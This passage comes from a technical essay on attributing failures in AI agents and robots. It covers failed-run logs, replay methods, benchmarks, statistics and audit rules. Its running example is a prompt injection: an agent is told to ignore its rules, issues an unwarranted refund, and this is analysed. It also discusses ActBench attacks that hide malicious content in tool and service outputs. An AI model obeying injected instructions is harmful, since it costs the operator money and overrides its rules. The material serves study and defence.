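Yu and colleagues found that the evidence was concentrated in a few words of each document and averaging over the whole text obscured it. Counting only the highest-scoring words and changing the error measure raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. Even then, an investigator should make claims about the 50 documents as a group.

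Word search is therefore a good way to find training examples that may have influenced an output, and retraining without them is the way to test whether they did. Similarly, Physical Intelligence's robot could have learned about air fryers from the two episodes the company found, but finding them does not establish how much they contributed.

### When the developer withholds the data

An auditor without access to the training data can't search it, retrain the model without part of it, or calculate influence scores. The methods that remain depend on what else the auditor can access.

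If the provider still offers the old version of a model, the auditor can run the same tests on both versions. This can show that an update changed the model's behaviour, but not that new data caused the change, because the developer may also have altered the training settings, instructions or filters.

An auditor can also test whether a model trained on a specific document by checking whether it can complete a long, unusual passage from the document word for word. A model that does this without web access almost certainly trained on a copy of the passage. Failure doesn't rule the document out, because models reproduce only part of what they train on. Publishers can prepare for this test by placing a unique invented sentence in their documents before a developer collects them.

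If the auditor has the model's weights, they can train a copy further on suspect data. If the copy then starts recommending a fraudulent product, the test shows that such data can cause the behaviour, but the original model may have acquired it another way.

It is better for the developer to run the tests on its own computers. The auditor chooses the outputs and the groups of examples to remove, and the developer retrains the model and returns the results. This protects the data, but the auditor needs evidence that the developer used the right dataset. If the developer deposited hashes of the dataset's files with a regulator before the incident, the auditor can check that the files have not changed since.

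The auditor can also pick a random stretch of the original training and ask the developer to repeat it from saved weights. If the data and settings are right, the resulting weights should closely match the next saved set, apart from rounding differences. This works only if the developer kept those weights and the order of the examples. If the developer refuses or no longer has them, the auditor can still report what the model does, but should record the origin of that behavior in the training data as undecided.

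## Finding the step that made a language-model agent fail

Training data can explain why a language model tends to make a certain mistake, but an investigator with the log of a failed run also needs to find the step where the agent went wrong. A run can contain hundreds of steps, and an early error may not become apparent until the last one.

### The decisive step

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to grant the refund, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The harm occurs at the third step, when the money leaves the firm's account, but that step only carries out the decision made in the second. An engineer who examined only the tool call would find a valid request for a real order.

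Researchers therefore look for the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction turns failure into success. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, write Z(τ) = 1 if a run τ fails and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeds. The decisive step is then

t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τᵗ) = 0 },

where τᵗ is the run with the mistake at step t corrected. The steps before t stay the same, and the later ones change to fit the correction. The definition needs the word "earliest" because cancelling the tool call would also have prevented the refund. Looking up the order came first, but it wasn't a mistake, so it doesn't qualify.

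*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. Suppose a second agent has to check every refund, and it approves this one. The decisive step is still the decision to grant the refund under the first definition, but under this one it is the second agent's approval, because the run could have recovered until then. Both answers are reasonable, but they would lead an engineer to examine different agents.

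### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a collection of 184 failures by teams of language-model agents trying to answer practical questions with tools such as web browsers. An algorithm assembled most of the teams, each for a single question. The other failures come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents.

Three experts divided up the logs. For each failure, they recorded the responsible agent, the decisive step, the reason and whether they were sure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until all three agreed, then checked one another's work. Labelling took 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per failure. The experts judged from the logs what a correction would have done, without re-running the agents.

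The researchers then tested three ways of having a language model read a log:

- **All at once.** The model receives the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step.** The model receives one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search.** The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

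A model that reads the log step by step can stop too soon, at a harmless mistake. Binary search requires it to choose the correct half of the remaining steps each time. A log of 29 steps takes about five choices, so a model that gets each one right 80% of the time finds the step that caused the failure in only 33% of logs.

At best, the models named the right agent in 53.5% of failures and the right step in 14.2%. For Magentic-One's failures, the best step accuracy was 8.8%. The step is harder to identify partly because there are more steps than agents to choose from. Magentic-One's logs average 29 steps, so a random guess has about a 1 in 29 chance of naming the right step and a 1 in 5 chance of naming the right agent. A model can also name the wrong step but the right agent, if the same agent acted at both steps.

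### Scores in 2026

Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the logs to several of them in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the right step in 52.4% of failures by the algorithm-generated teams, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 39.3% of failures by Magentic-One. These percentages are consistent with test sets of about 63 and 28 failures, so the second score would be only 11 correct answers.

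The method in *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) first estimates which earlier steps each step relied on, then checks whether that step used their information correctly. It then reads the whole log, taking these checks into account, but can overrule them. In one log, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart, but the next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy. Later agents repeated the error, but it began with that misreading.

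The table gives the highest step accuracy in each study's main comparison. The reference answer is the correct answer to the task the agent failed. Developers usually have it during testing, but someone investigating a real incident may not.

| Benchmark | Failures | Reference answer | Step accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, algorithm-generated teams | Natural | No | 54.0% | Guo and colleagues |
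| Who&When, Magentic-One | Natural | No | 31.0% | Guo and colleagues |
| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One | Planted | No | 80.9% | Guo and colleagues |
| Who&When Pro, DyLAN | Planted | No | 56.6% | Guo and colleagues |
| Who&When Pro, MetaGPT | Planted | No | 65.4% | Guo and colleagues |
| TraceElephant | Natural | No | 27.6% | Chen and colleagues |
| TraceElephant | Natural | Yes | 33.3% | Chen and colleagues |

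Liao, Zhai and colleagues also claim the best step accuracy on Who&When in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). They report gains over earlier methods of 3.45 percentage points on Magentic-One's failures and 4.40 on the others. Who&When has 58 Magentic-One failures, so a gain of 3.45 points means identifying the right step in two more of them.

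Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, uses planted errors. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, its developers replayed recorded runs up to a chosen step and inserted one error there, which gave them 12,326 labels without relying on expert judgment. But the same method for finding errors scored 80.9% on Magentic-One's planted failures and 31.0% on its natural ones. Planted errors may be easier to notice, and the planted runs also seem to be shorter. On planted runs with more than seven agent steps, the method's accuracy was 56.1%.

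The planted data can also accidentally reveal which step was planted. Magentic-One keeps a separate record of the instructions it gives its agents. Guo and colleagues found that in 636 of 811 runs, the planted step was the only one that differed from this record. They removed the record before testing, but scores from a study that kept it could partly reflect this clue.

Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 natural failures. Its logs include each agent's inputs and outputs, and researchers can rerun its environments. When the team removed the agents' inputs and the system descriptions, step accuracy fell from 30% to 17%. They estimate that at least 21% of Who&When's failures can't be reliably attributed from its logs, which contain only outputs. The TraceElephant study tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and defined the decisive step differently,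 so the benchmark's lower scores don't show that its failures are harder.

### What a model's internal activity reveals

A model's internal activity may contain information about which step failed even when the model names the wrong one. Zheng and colleagues tested this on seven open models with up to 7 billion parameters. They recorded each model's internal activity at the end of every step in a Who&When log and trained a linear probe to recognize the failing step. On new logs, they took the step that the probe scored highest as its answer.

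They then tried to make the models' written answers reflect this information. A language model contains many attention heads, parts that determine which earlier text influences the next word. The researchers found one group of heads that concentrated on the failing step and another that strongly influenced the written answer. They used the step favoured by the first group to adjust the second, a method they call grafting. The table shows step accuracy for two of the models.

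| Model and failures | Best written answer | Probe | Written answer after grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, algorithm-generated teams | 14.3% | 47.6% | 30.2% |
| Llama 3B, algorithm-generated teams | 22.2% | 46.0% | 34.9% |
| Qwen 7B, Magentic-One | 7.1% | 28.6% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3B, Magentic-One | 7.1% | 28.6% | 25.0% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode the failing step but don't output it. But the comparison favours the probe because it was trained on labelled logs. If the experts labelled mostly early steps or a particular agent, the probe could learn that pattern without detecting any mistakes. Training another probe on only the step's number and the agent's name would show how well these patterns alone predict the labels. The researchers also trained dozens of probes, at two points in every layer, and with about 28 Magentic-One test logs, the best probe could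 score well partly by chance.

*RECAST*, an attribution method unrelated to the driving-simulation study of the same name, found that raw internal activity separated failing steps from other steps only to a limited extent, so it trained another network to bring out the difference. This is less optimistic than the earlier probe result, but both can be right, because the probe found the failing step in under half of logs.

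The largest current models may not have the same gap. GPT-5.6 Terra's written answers were more accurate than any of the small models' probes, but outside researchers can't probe it to check because its weights are not public.

### Redrawing one decision

All these methods compare a model's answer with a label. Shah's Causal Agent Replay instead tests each step by running the agent again:

1. Restore the state just before step k, with all earlier actions as recorded.
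2. Let the same model choose step k again, without correcting it.
3. Let the agent continue to the end, making every later decision afresh.
4. Repeat this many times and calculate how often the bad outcome occurs.
5. Compare that rate with the original run, and do the same for every other step.

Suppose the customer-service agent decides to grant the refund 30% of the time when it receives the manipulative message, and always calls the tool once it has decided. The original run ended in a refund, so its refund rate is 100%.

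| Step redrawn | Runs that end in a refund | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 30% | −70 |
| Deciding on the refund | 30% | −70 |
| Calling the refund tool | 100% | 0 |
| Writing the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

A different order lookup would not have changed anything, but the lookup seems to matter as much as the refund decision because the agent makes every later choice again, including that decision. Any step before a decisive one will therefore show an effect.

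Shah picks the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Choosing again after that step no longer rescues the run. In the example, this rule correctly selects the decision. With 20 runs per step, a refund rate of 30% has a 95% interval of about 15% to 52%, which is well below 100%.

The rule can select a different step as the number of runs grows. Suppose the agent reverses its earlier decision 5% of the time when it chooses the tool call again. In 20 runs, this effect is too small to detect, so the rule selects the decision. In 1,000 runs, the interval excludes zero, so the rule selects the tool call, which is the step Shah warns against blaming. An investigator can avoid this by setting a minimum effect size in advance.

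Redrawing also fails if the model always makes the same mistake. If the agent granted the refund every time it received the message, no redraw would change the outcome. Causal Agent Replay has other interventions for such cases, such as forcing a different action or changing what a tool returned. Editing the message to remove the manipulative instruction would show that the message caused the refund.

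**Failures that need two mistakes.** Shah tested whether the method could share credit between two steps that cause a failure only together. The test used a simple simulated process with three steps and no language model, in which the outcome was bad only if the first two steps both went wrong. If a redrawn step goes wrong with probability q, redrawing both lowers the chance of a bad outcome from 1 to q², a total effect of 1 − q². The published total of 0.91 implies that q is 0.3.

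Testing one step at a time counts too much. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, for an effect of 0.91, and redrawing only the second has an effect of 0.70. These add up to 1.61. Shah therefore also estimates each step's Shapley value, its average effect over all orders of fixing the steps. The exact value for each of the two steps is

½ × (0.30 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.30) = 0.455.

The method estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the first two steps and about zero for the third, so it recovered the planted interaction. This is a useful check of the calculation, but it is not evidence that the method works on real agents, whose steps depend on each other in more complicated ways.

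### Replacing a step with a correction

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests each step of a failed run by replacing it with a corrected version instead of resampling it. A language model proposes three small corrections for each step. The method inserts each correction, re-runs the steps that follow, and counts the step as responsible if at least one correction leads to success. If several work, it keeps the one that changes the fewest words. This test is close to the definition of a decisive step, whereas resampling only gives the agent another chance to choose well.

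CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) across four benchmarks. It re-ran the later steps on only one benchmark, a set of short programming tasks, where it repaired 201 runs. On the other three, which covered arithmetic, web research and medical questions, a model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed, so nearly two-thirds of the repairs were predicted rather than observed. The programming figures also contain an error: the paper lists 523 successes and 488 failures among 947 tasks, but these add up to 1,011.

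A method can repair a failed run without showing which step caused the failure. On the programming tasks, a simpler method that let the model revise its own answer repaired 80.3% of failures, about twice CausalFlow's rate. Its larger changes fixed more programs but made it harder to tell which step was at fault.

Success after a correction may also be luck. If a restarted agent succeeds 20% of the time whatever the correction, at least one of three attempts will succeed 49% of the time. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, add a control for this. They restore the run twice, once with the proposed correction and once with the agent's original action, and let the agent continue five times from each:

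causal repair = success rate after the correction − success rate after the original action.

The 62 failures come from a simulated back office for an online shop. In one 44-step run, the agent issued refunds for late deliveries, but its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Most of the 13 models that read the log proposed a new email at step 43. For seven of them, all five continuations from the new email succeeded, compared with one of five from the original. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead made the outcome worse by raising a refund at step 42 from €2.66 to €12.26. None of its five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five from the original refund.

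The control makes a large difference because 27.7% of runs succeeded when Canale and Soulis restarted them from a random step with the original action. The best model, Grok 4.7, had a causal repair of 51.3 points, but no difference between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Canale and Soulis also compared repairs with labels. For each failure, they used the step that most other models chose as the label. GPT-6 Astra chose that step in 87% of failures, more than any other model, but ranked eighth at repairing them. Corrections at the most popular step had an average causal repair of 48.1 points, and corrections at other steps averaged 30.5. Many of these failures could therefore be repaired at more than one step, which a benchmark with a single correct label can't reflect.

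### Failures inherited from earlier changes

The effects of an agent's mistake may remain in files or accounts outside its log. If the customer-service agent issues a wrong refund and someone deletes it from the log, the agent will continue as if the refund had never happened, but the money will still be gone. An investigator who wants to know the refund's whole effect must also restore the account.

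Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, measured this type of effect in software maintenance. They collected 304 bugs from 54 Python projects, grouped them into 100 chains of related bugs, and had seven language models fix the bugs in each chain in order. In one condition, each bug started from code that contained the human developers' fixes for the earlier bugs. In the other, the models had to build on their own earlier fixes. On average, they fixed 58.9% of the bugs in the first condition and 36.5% in the second.

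To identify the failures that agents had inherited, the researchers looked at later bugs that an agent had failed to fix in its own version of the code. In 318 of 663 cases (48%), the same model fixed the bug when it started from the developers' version. The share was 43% for the second bug in a chain and 52% for the third.

Some of those second attempts may have succeeded by luck, but the overall success rates support the estimate. Agents fixed the second bug 64.3% of the time when they started from the developers' earlier fixes, but only 39.3% of the time when they started from their own. That is 25 extra failures per 100 bugs, or 41% of the failures on the second bug. A similar calculation for the third bug gives about 55%. When agents started from the developers' code, they fixed the later bugs more often than the first, so the later bugs weren't harder in themselves.

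Most inherited failures came from earlier fixes that had changed too little. Among the failures Jin and colleagues could trace to a single file, such fixes were about nine times as common as fixes that had changed too much. In one project, the developers' fix covered five files, but the agent edited only the two named in the bug report. A later test then failed even though the agent had edited the right file correctly. Letting agents keep their conversation from earlier bugs made almost no difference to the average (36.9% compared with 36.5%), probably because the fault was already in the code.

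These omissions are not always the agent's fault. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some later tests depend on changes that nobody could have inferred from the earlier bug report. The comparison replaces all the earlier fixes at once, so it can't show which one caused the failure on the third bug.

### Reading the log or running the agent again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that someone reading a finished log can't tell what caused a failure from what happened alongside it. In the refund case, a reader might blame the customer's angry tone, which appears in the same message as the manipulative instruction. Removing the angry words and running the agent again would test that explanation. Readers can also score well on labelled benchmarks for the wrong reasons. Canale and Soulis cite a study by Naagarajan and Streif in which always naming the last step was correct for 67% to 96% of failures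 on existing benchmarks.

The main argument for reading is that it works on any log and costs very little. Guo and colleagues estimate that their method cost about $1.90 for 1,228 failed runs. Redrawing every step of a 44-step run 20 times takes 19,800 agent steps if each new run is as long as the original. Reading is also possible when the environment no longer exists, or when repeating an action would send real money or emails. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools, so repeating an action has no such effects. But *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that powerful models are expensive to use as readers and can be unreliable on long runs. One of the models in *ReplayRCA*, GPT-6 Luna, read the same 62 logs twice and chose the same step in only 74% of them.

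TraceElephant also gives some support for reading over re-running. Running the agent again raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3% with the reference answer, and from 26.1% to 27.6% without it. However, Chen and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with experts' labels, so if a re-run showed that the experts had chosen the wrong step, the better answer would count as an error.

The two approaches work well together. An investigator can have a model read the log and suggest three steps, then test only those. This takes 120 continuations, with 20 after each correction and 20 after each original action, compared with 880 for redrawing all 44 steps. The investigator could still miss the decisive step if the model doesn't suggest it, so it is worth having several models read the log.

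Pakhomov and Nijkamp would accept an estimate from a log, without a re-run, if the method behind it had already proved accurate on a representative set of failures whose causes researchers had confirmed by intervention. A company could build such a set from its own agent's failures in a test environment, then use the method on logs from customers' accounts, where it can't run the agent again. Planted errors alone would be a poor substitute, because Guo and colleagues' method did much better on Magentic-One's planted failures than on its natural ones.

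## Testing an attribution and reporting it

A method that finds planted errors may still be wrong about a natural failure, so an investigator should check an attribution before anyone redesigns a robot or blames a supplier. Suppose an investigator has concluded that the warehouse robot hit the box because perception reported the box too late. The table lists five checks on that conclusion, in the order to do them.

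| Check | In the warehouse | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Planted fault | Delay perception's report in a run that went well, then apply the same method | The method misses a known cause or names the wrong component |
| Placebo change | Replace perception's list of objects with an identical copy | Inserting data changes the outcome, whatever the data contain |
| Different replacement value | Add ordinary measurement error to the corrected box position | The effect depends on an unrealistic correction |
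| Second method | Compare the report's timing with its timing in runs where the robot stopped | The method's own assumptions produced the result |
| Prediction on new cases | Predict where the robot will stop at another speed, then run it | The explanation fits only the case that suggested it |

Engineers should plant faults in every component that the method could identify as the cause of a failure. If every planted fault were in perception, a method that always identified perception as the cause would pass the test. ACAV, the crash-analysis tool, passed a test with faults planted only in prediction and planning. Engineers should also apply the method to runs with no fault, to find out how often it identifies one anyway. For language-model agents, they may have to build their own tools for planting faults, because current agent frameworks rarely let testers inject faults such as timeouts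 or unreachable services (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*).

A placebo should match the real change in everything except the content under test. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an example from *The Memory Curse* (2026), which tested language models in repeated cooperation games. Replacing most of an 80-round history with invented records of cooperation raised one model's cooperation from 6.9% to 97.4%. The history stayed the same length, so length alone could not explain the low cooperation. A message's apparent source can matter too. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct a wrong claim when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared as their own thought. So if an investigator inserts a correction as a user message, the placebo should also be a user message.

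The choice of replacement value can change a result greatly. One camera's measured contribution ranged from about 31 to 93 points depending on the replacement value. A second method helps only if it can fail in a different way. For example, two methods that use the same simulator will agree even if the simulated brakes are too strong.

Predictions about a new case can distinguish between explanations that fit the original case equally well. The warehouse robot's perception may need 0.9 seconds to recognize a box, or it may recognize boxes only within 1.2 metres. At 2 metres per second, both explanations predict that it reports the box from 1.2 metres away. At 1 metre per second, the robot needs 0.45 metres to stop after the report. If perception needs 0.9 seconds, it reports the box from 2.1 metres away and the robot stops 1.65 metres short. If perception recognizes boxes only within 1.2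 metres, the robot stops 0.75 metres short.

The investigator should write down the prediction before the run. Testing on new cases also protects against false alarms. Someone who tests 20 harmless changes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one.

### A figure that described the benchmark

Pakhomov and Nijkamp's study of attacks on agents shows how a correct percentage can suggest a false cause. They analysed ActBench, which contains 300 pairs of agent tasks. Each pair has a harmless version and a version in which an attacker has hidden malicious content. In some tasks, the content reaches the agent in a service response (data returned by an outside service). In others, it comes from a local source, such as a file, the agent's memory or a tool description.

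In 266 of the 300 pairs, an automatic rule identified the channel that delivered the content leading to unsafe actions.

| | Service responses | Local sources |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled tasks | 225 (84.6%) | 41 (15.4%) |
| Attack runs | 13,500 | 2,460 |
| Successful attacks | 7,810 (84.9%) | 1,389 (15.1%) |
| Success rate of attacks | 57.9% | 56.5% |
| Failure rate on harmless versions | 13.5% | 8.8% |

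Service responses carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but this share reflects how the benchmark's developers distributed the tasks, not how dangerous the channel is. Service responses carried the malicious content in 84.6% of the labelled tasks, and each task has 60 attack runs, so they would account for 84.6% of successful attacks even if both channels were equally dangerous. If each channel had kept its success rate but had the same number of tasks, the share for service responses would have been 50.6%.

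To compare how dangerous two channels are, an investigator needs the success rate within each. A common measure is the odds ratio, which divides the odds of success (successes divided by failures) in one channel by the odds in the other, so a ratio of 1 means the odds are equal. After adjusting for the type of harmful behaviour and the method of attack, Pakhomov and Nijkamp obtained a ratio of 1.15, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The odds of success through service responses could be from about a third lower than through local sources to twice as high.

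This interval is wide despite almost 16,000 attack runs because only 41 tasks used local sources, and running the same task 60 times does not add tasks. The adjustment also relies on little data, because only one attack method had tasks in both groups, and just 12 of those tasks used local sources.

The researchers also tried to count only runs in which they could find the point where the agent first received the malicious content. They found it in 96.7% of runs with service responses but only 69.3% of runs with local sources. Among these runs, attacks succeeded 65.8% of the time through local sources and 58.5% through service responses, but the excluded runs could easily have changed that comparison. Before calculating any results, the researchers had required that they find this point in at least 70% of runs for each channel. Local sources fell short, so they declared the comparison impossible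 to evaluate.

The harmless versions served as a placebo check. They contained no malicious content, yet agents failed them more often in the service-response group, so the two groups of tasks differed in other ways too. A check of the labels was less useful because the language-model agent reviewing them received the automatic rule's answer along with each task. It agreed with the rule on all 50 tasks it reviewed.

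A robot manufacturer could make the same mistake with its accident records. If 85% of its robots have a camera from one supplier, about 85% of collisions will involve that camera even if it is no worse than any other.

### How little ten trials settle

Huo and colleagues point out that when an agent fails once, developers may be unable to tell a genuine defect from a chance result. Repeated trials help, but ten are rarely enough. In the camera-fault tests on a real robot arm, the arm succeeded in 9 of 10 trials with a black scene image and 5 of 10 with a frozen one. The Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably consistent with such a result:

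[ p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 9 successes in 10 trials, the interval is about 60% to 98%. For 5 in 10, it is about 24% to 76%. Even 10 successes in 10 trials are consistent with a true rate of 72%.

The two intervals overlap, but the rates could still differ, so it is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself. A standard method that combines the two Wilson intervals gives a range from about zero to 68 percentage points. The black image may therefore be much less harmful than the frozen one, or hardly different.

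An engineer can estimate the number of trials needed in each condition before starting:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected success rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it exists. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes 196 trials in each condition. Near 50%, where results vary most, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 390 in each. If a trial with a real arm lasts 3 minutes, the first comparison's 392 trials across both conditions take almost 20 hours.

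In simulation, an engineer can reduce the number of runs needed by giving both conditions the same starting states and random numbers. If a change turns success into failure in 10 of every 100 pairs of runs and never does the reverse, fewer than 80 pairs are enough. If it turns success into failure in 15 of every 100 pairs and failure into success in 5, the net effect is the same, but the engineer needs about 150 pairs.

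### Hindsight and the boundary of an audit

Someone who knows that the robot hit a box will search the log for signs of the box. A faint detection two seconds earlier may then look like an obvious warning, although the software had ignored hundreds of similar detections that turned out to be reflections. To reduce this bias, an investigator can give reviewers extracts that end before the collision, mixed with extracts from uneventful trips. If the reviewers flag as many warnings in the uneventful trips as in the extracts from before the collision, the detection was weak evidence of an obstacle. Hindsight can also make a reasonable setting look like a mistake, so the investigator should also test any proposed alternative on ordinary trips.

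An audit can find causes only in the components it examines, so one limited to software can find only software causes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion that comes from treating one part, such as a single component, as enough to assess the whole. After the Tempe crash, a software audit could have stopped at Uber's path prediction and delayed braking. The NTSB also found that an inadequate safety culture at Uber had contributed to the operator's distraction, and better software would not have corrected the company's supervision of its operators.

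Other industries have long included people and organizations in their investigations. *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (Hollnagel and Speziali, 2008) describes a method that the Swedish nuclear industry had used since the 1990s and that gives equal attention to human, organizational and technical factors. HSE's *Human factors in accident investigations*, guidance from the British safety regulator, advises investigators to ask why human failures occurred, because finding the underlying causes is key to preventing similar accidents.

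A report can give organizational and technical factors equal attention without assigning them equal shares of the cause. No one can rerun a crash with better company supervision, so evidence about an organization comes from documents, interviews and comparisons with other companies. A report should therefore not give safety culture a percentage next to the measured effect of a processor. The audit also needs a boundary, because every robot accident can be traced back to decisions as remote as buying the robot. A practical rule is to include anything that someone could have changed and that could plausibly have contributed to the outcome, and to state what the audit left out.

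### What a report should state

Readers should be able to judge an attribution without trusting the investigator. The table lists what a report must include, with invented results for the warehouse robot on a dusty floor.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Would earlier detection or a faster processor have prevented this collision? |
| Components considered | Perception, planner, processor, brakes and floor; staff training and aisle layout left out |
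| Access | Full logs, a runnable copy and a robot of the same model; no training data |
| Replay fidelity | The unchanged robot hit the box in 50 of 50 replays (95% interval 93–100%) |
| Interventions made | True box position from 3 metres onward; processing delay cut from 0.2 to 0.05 seconds; both together |
| Effect sizes | Collisions in 0 of 50 runs with the true position (0–7%) and 29 of 50 with the faster processor (44–71%) |
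| Interactions | No collisions in 50 runs with both changes, so the faster processor added nothing measurable once the position was right |
| What could not be tested | Why perception was late, because the manufacturer withheld the training data |

The report should also include the results of the five checks, especially any that failed. For an agent, the replay certificate goes under replay fidelity.

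An attribution can go out of date. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. If the company installs a new planner, the table still explains the old collision but no longer predicts how much a faster processor would help.

### Transparency levels and audit rules

IEEE 7001-2021 is a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems from the engineering association IEEE. According to IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, it has five levels for each group of people who need information, including users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, give shortened versions of the draft levels for robots. For accident investigators, each level includes the ones below it:

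1. A device records the situation around the robot and can play it back.
2. A log stores sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs with dates and times.
3. The log follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions.
4. The log also includes the reasons for those decisions.
5. The designers provide tools that help investigators visualize the log.

These levels mainly help an investigator establish what happened. None requires a runnable copy of the software, so a robot could reach level 5 even if nobody outside the company could replay its decisions. They also don't require replay fidelity, effect sizes or interactions. The draft's requirements for safety certifiers come closer to meeting these needs, since higher levels may require source code, the materials needed to repeat the developer's tests, and details of the training data.

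IEEE includes interactions between subsystems in the published standard's scope, and its general principle is that it should always be possible to understand why and how a system behaved as it did. The draft's minimum requirement was much weaker. A robot complied if it reached level 1 for a single group, and a user manual was enough for level 1 for users, so a robot with a manual and no recorder could comply. In their 2021 paper, Winfield and colleagues warn that simply calling a system "compliant" would be misleading, and ask that the level reached in each group be reported.

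The draft ethical black box that Winfield and colleagues published in 2022 could serve as the open logging standard that level 3 requires. But its fields for decisions and reasons are optional, so a robot could follow the draft without reaching level 3 or 4.

Rules for AI audits focus more on the auditor and the report. On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on independent AI audits, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, audit reports must include the audit's scope and objectives, its results with supporting documents, and remediation measures. The scope would cover the question and probably the components considered. But a report could meet these requirements without including how often an unchanged replay agreed with the original or how uncertain an effect was.

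The California laws cover audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so they may not cover an investigation of a single robot collision. They do not require any company to obtain an audit.

Brundage and colleagues propose that reports on the most advanced AI developers state the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Their four levels of assurance describe how much an auditor has verified independently. At level 1, which they call the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. The warehouse report would be more useful with this scale, because "full logs" are weaker evidence if the manufacturer selected the files.

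### Who runs the audit

Often only the manufacturer can decode the logs or run the software. After the Tempe crash, for example, Uber itself replayed the sensor data through its newer software. The IEEE Standards Association notes that makers of driverless cars often shared data from simple crash recorders voluntarily, but the data showed only what had gone wrong, not why.

The main argument for outside access is that a manufacturer has a stake in which cause is found. It may prefer to blame a wet floor rather than a planner installed in 10,000 robots. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News that industry could not be expected to "grade its own homework" (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). An outsider who receives only a summary also can't tell whether the company left out an inconvenient test.

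The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, argues that evaluators need access to model weights and infrastructure to detect some risks. It supports draft EU rules that would give the European Commission this access when evaluating general-purpose AI models, along with every other level of access that the provider's own employees have.

Manufacturers already object to recording on privacy and trade-secret grounds, and outside access adds the risk of leaked model weights. The company's engineers also understand the system best, and an outsider may mistake a normal warning for a fault. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, accepts that outside assessments can add independence and expertise, and describes them as a complement to internal ones in appropriate contexts.

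Brundage and colleagues suggest guarding against leaks by having auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices, with penalties for any breach. Secure computing environments could let auditors test a model without copying it, and keep the company from observing the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only on small models not in commercial use.

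The objection about expertise is harder to answer, because many people who understand these systems have worked for the companies that build them. California's laws bar an auditor from assigning anyone to an audit who had material responsibility for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under an independent lead auditor if a long waiting period would exclude too many experts.

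An auditor's independence also depends on who pays. An auditor may expect more work after a favourable result, even if the fee does not depend on it. Rules in other industries often treat an audit firm's independence as threatened if one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that auditors of advanced AI could stay below those limits, because there are so few companies to audit. They call for urgent research into ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they audit.

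If a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse conclusions, as financial auditors do. This makes sense for a claim the company has to prove, such as that its robots are safe. It works less well for attributing a failure, because a missing log is not evidence that the planner failed rather than the brakes. The auditor should report the company's explanation as unverified and the cause as undetermined.

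An outside auditor can still test the manufacturer's method without reading the logs. The auditor could run 20 trips with a robot of the same model, secretly tilting the camera in some, loading the processor in others and changing nothing in the rest. The manufacturer would then analyse the logs and name the cause for each trip. If it got 18 right, the 95% interval for its accuracy would be 70% to 97%. That would give the auditor some reason to trust the manufacturer's explanation of the real collision, provided the test had included that kind of cause.
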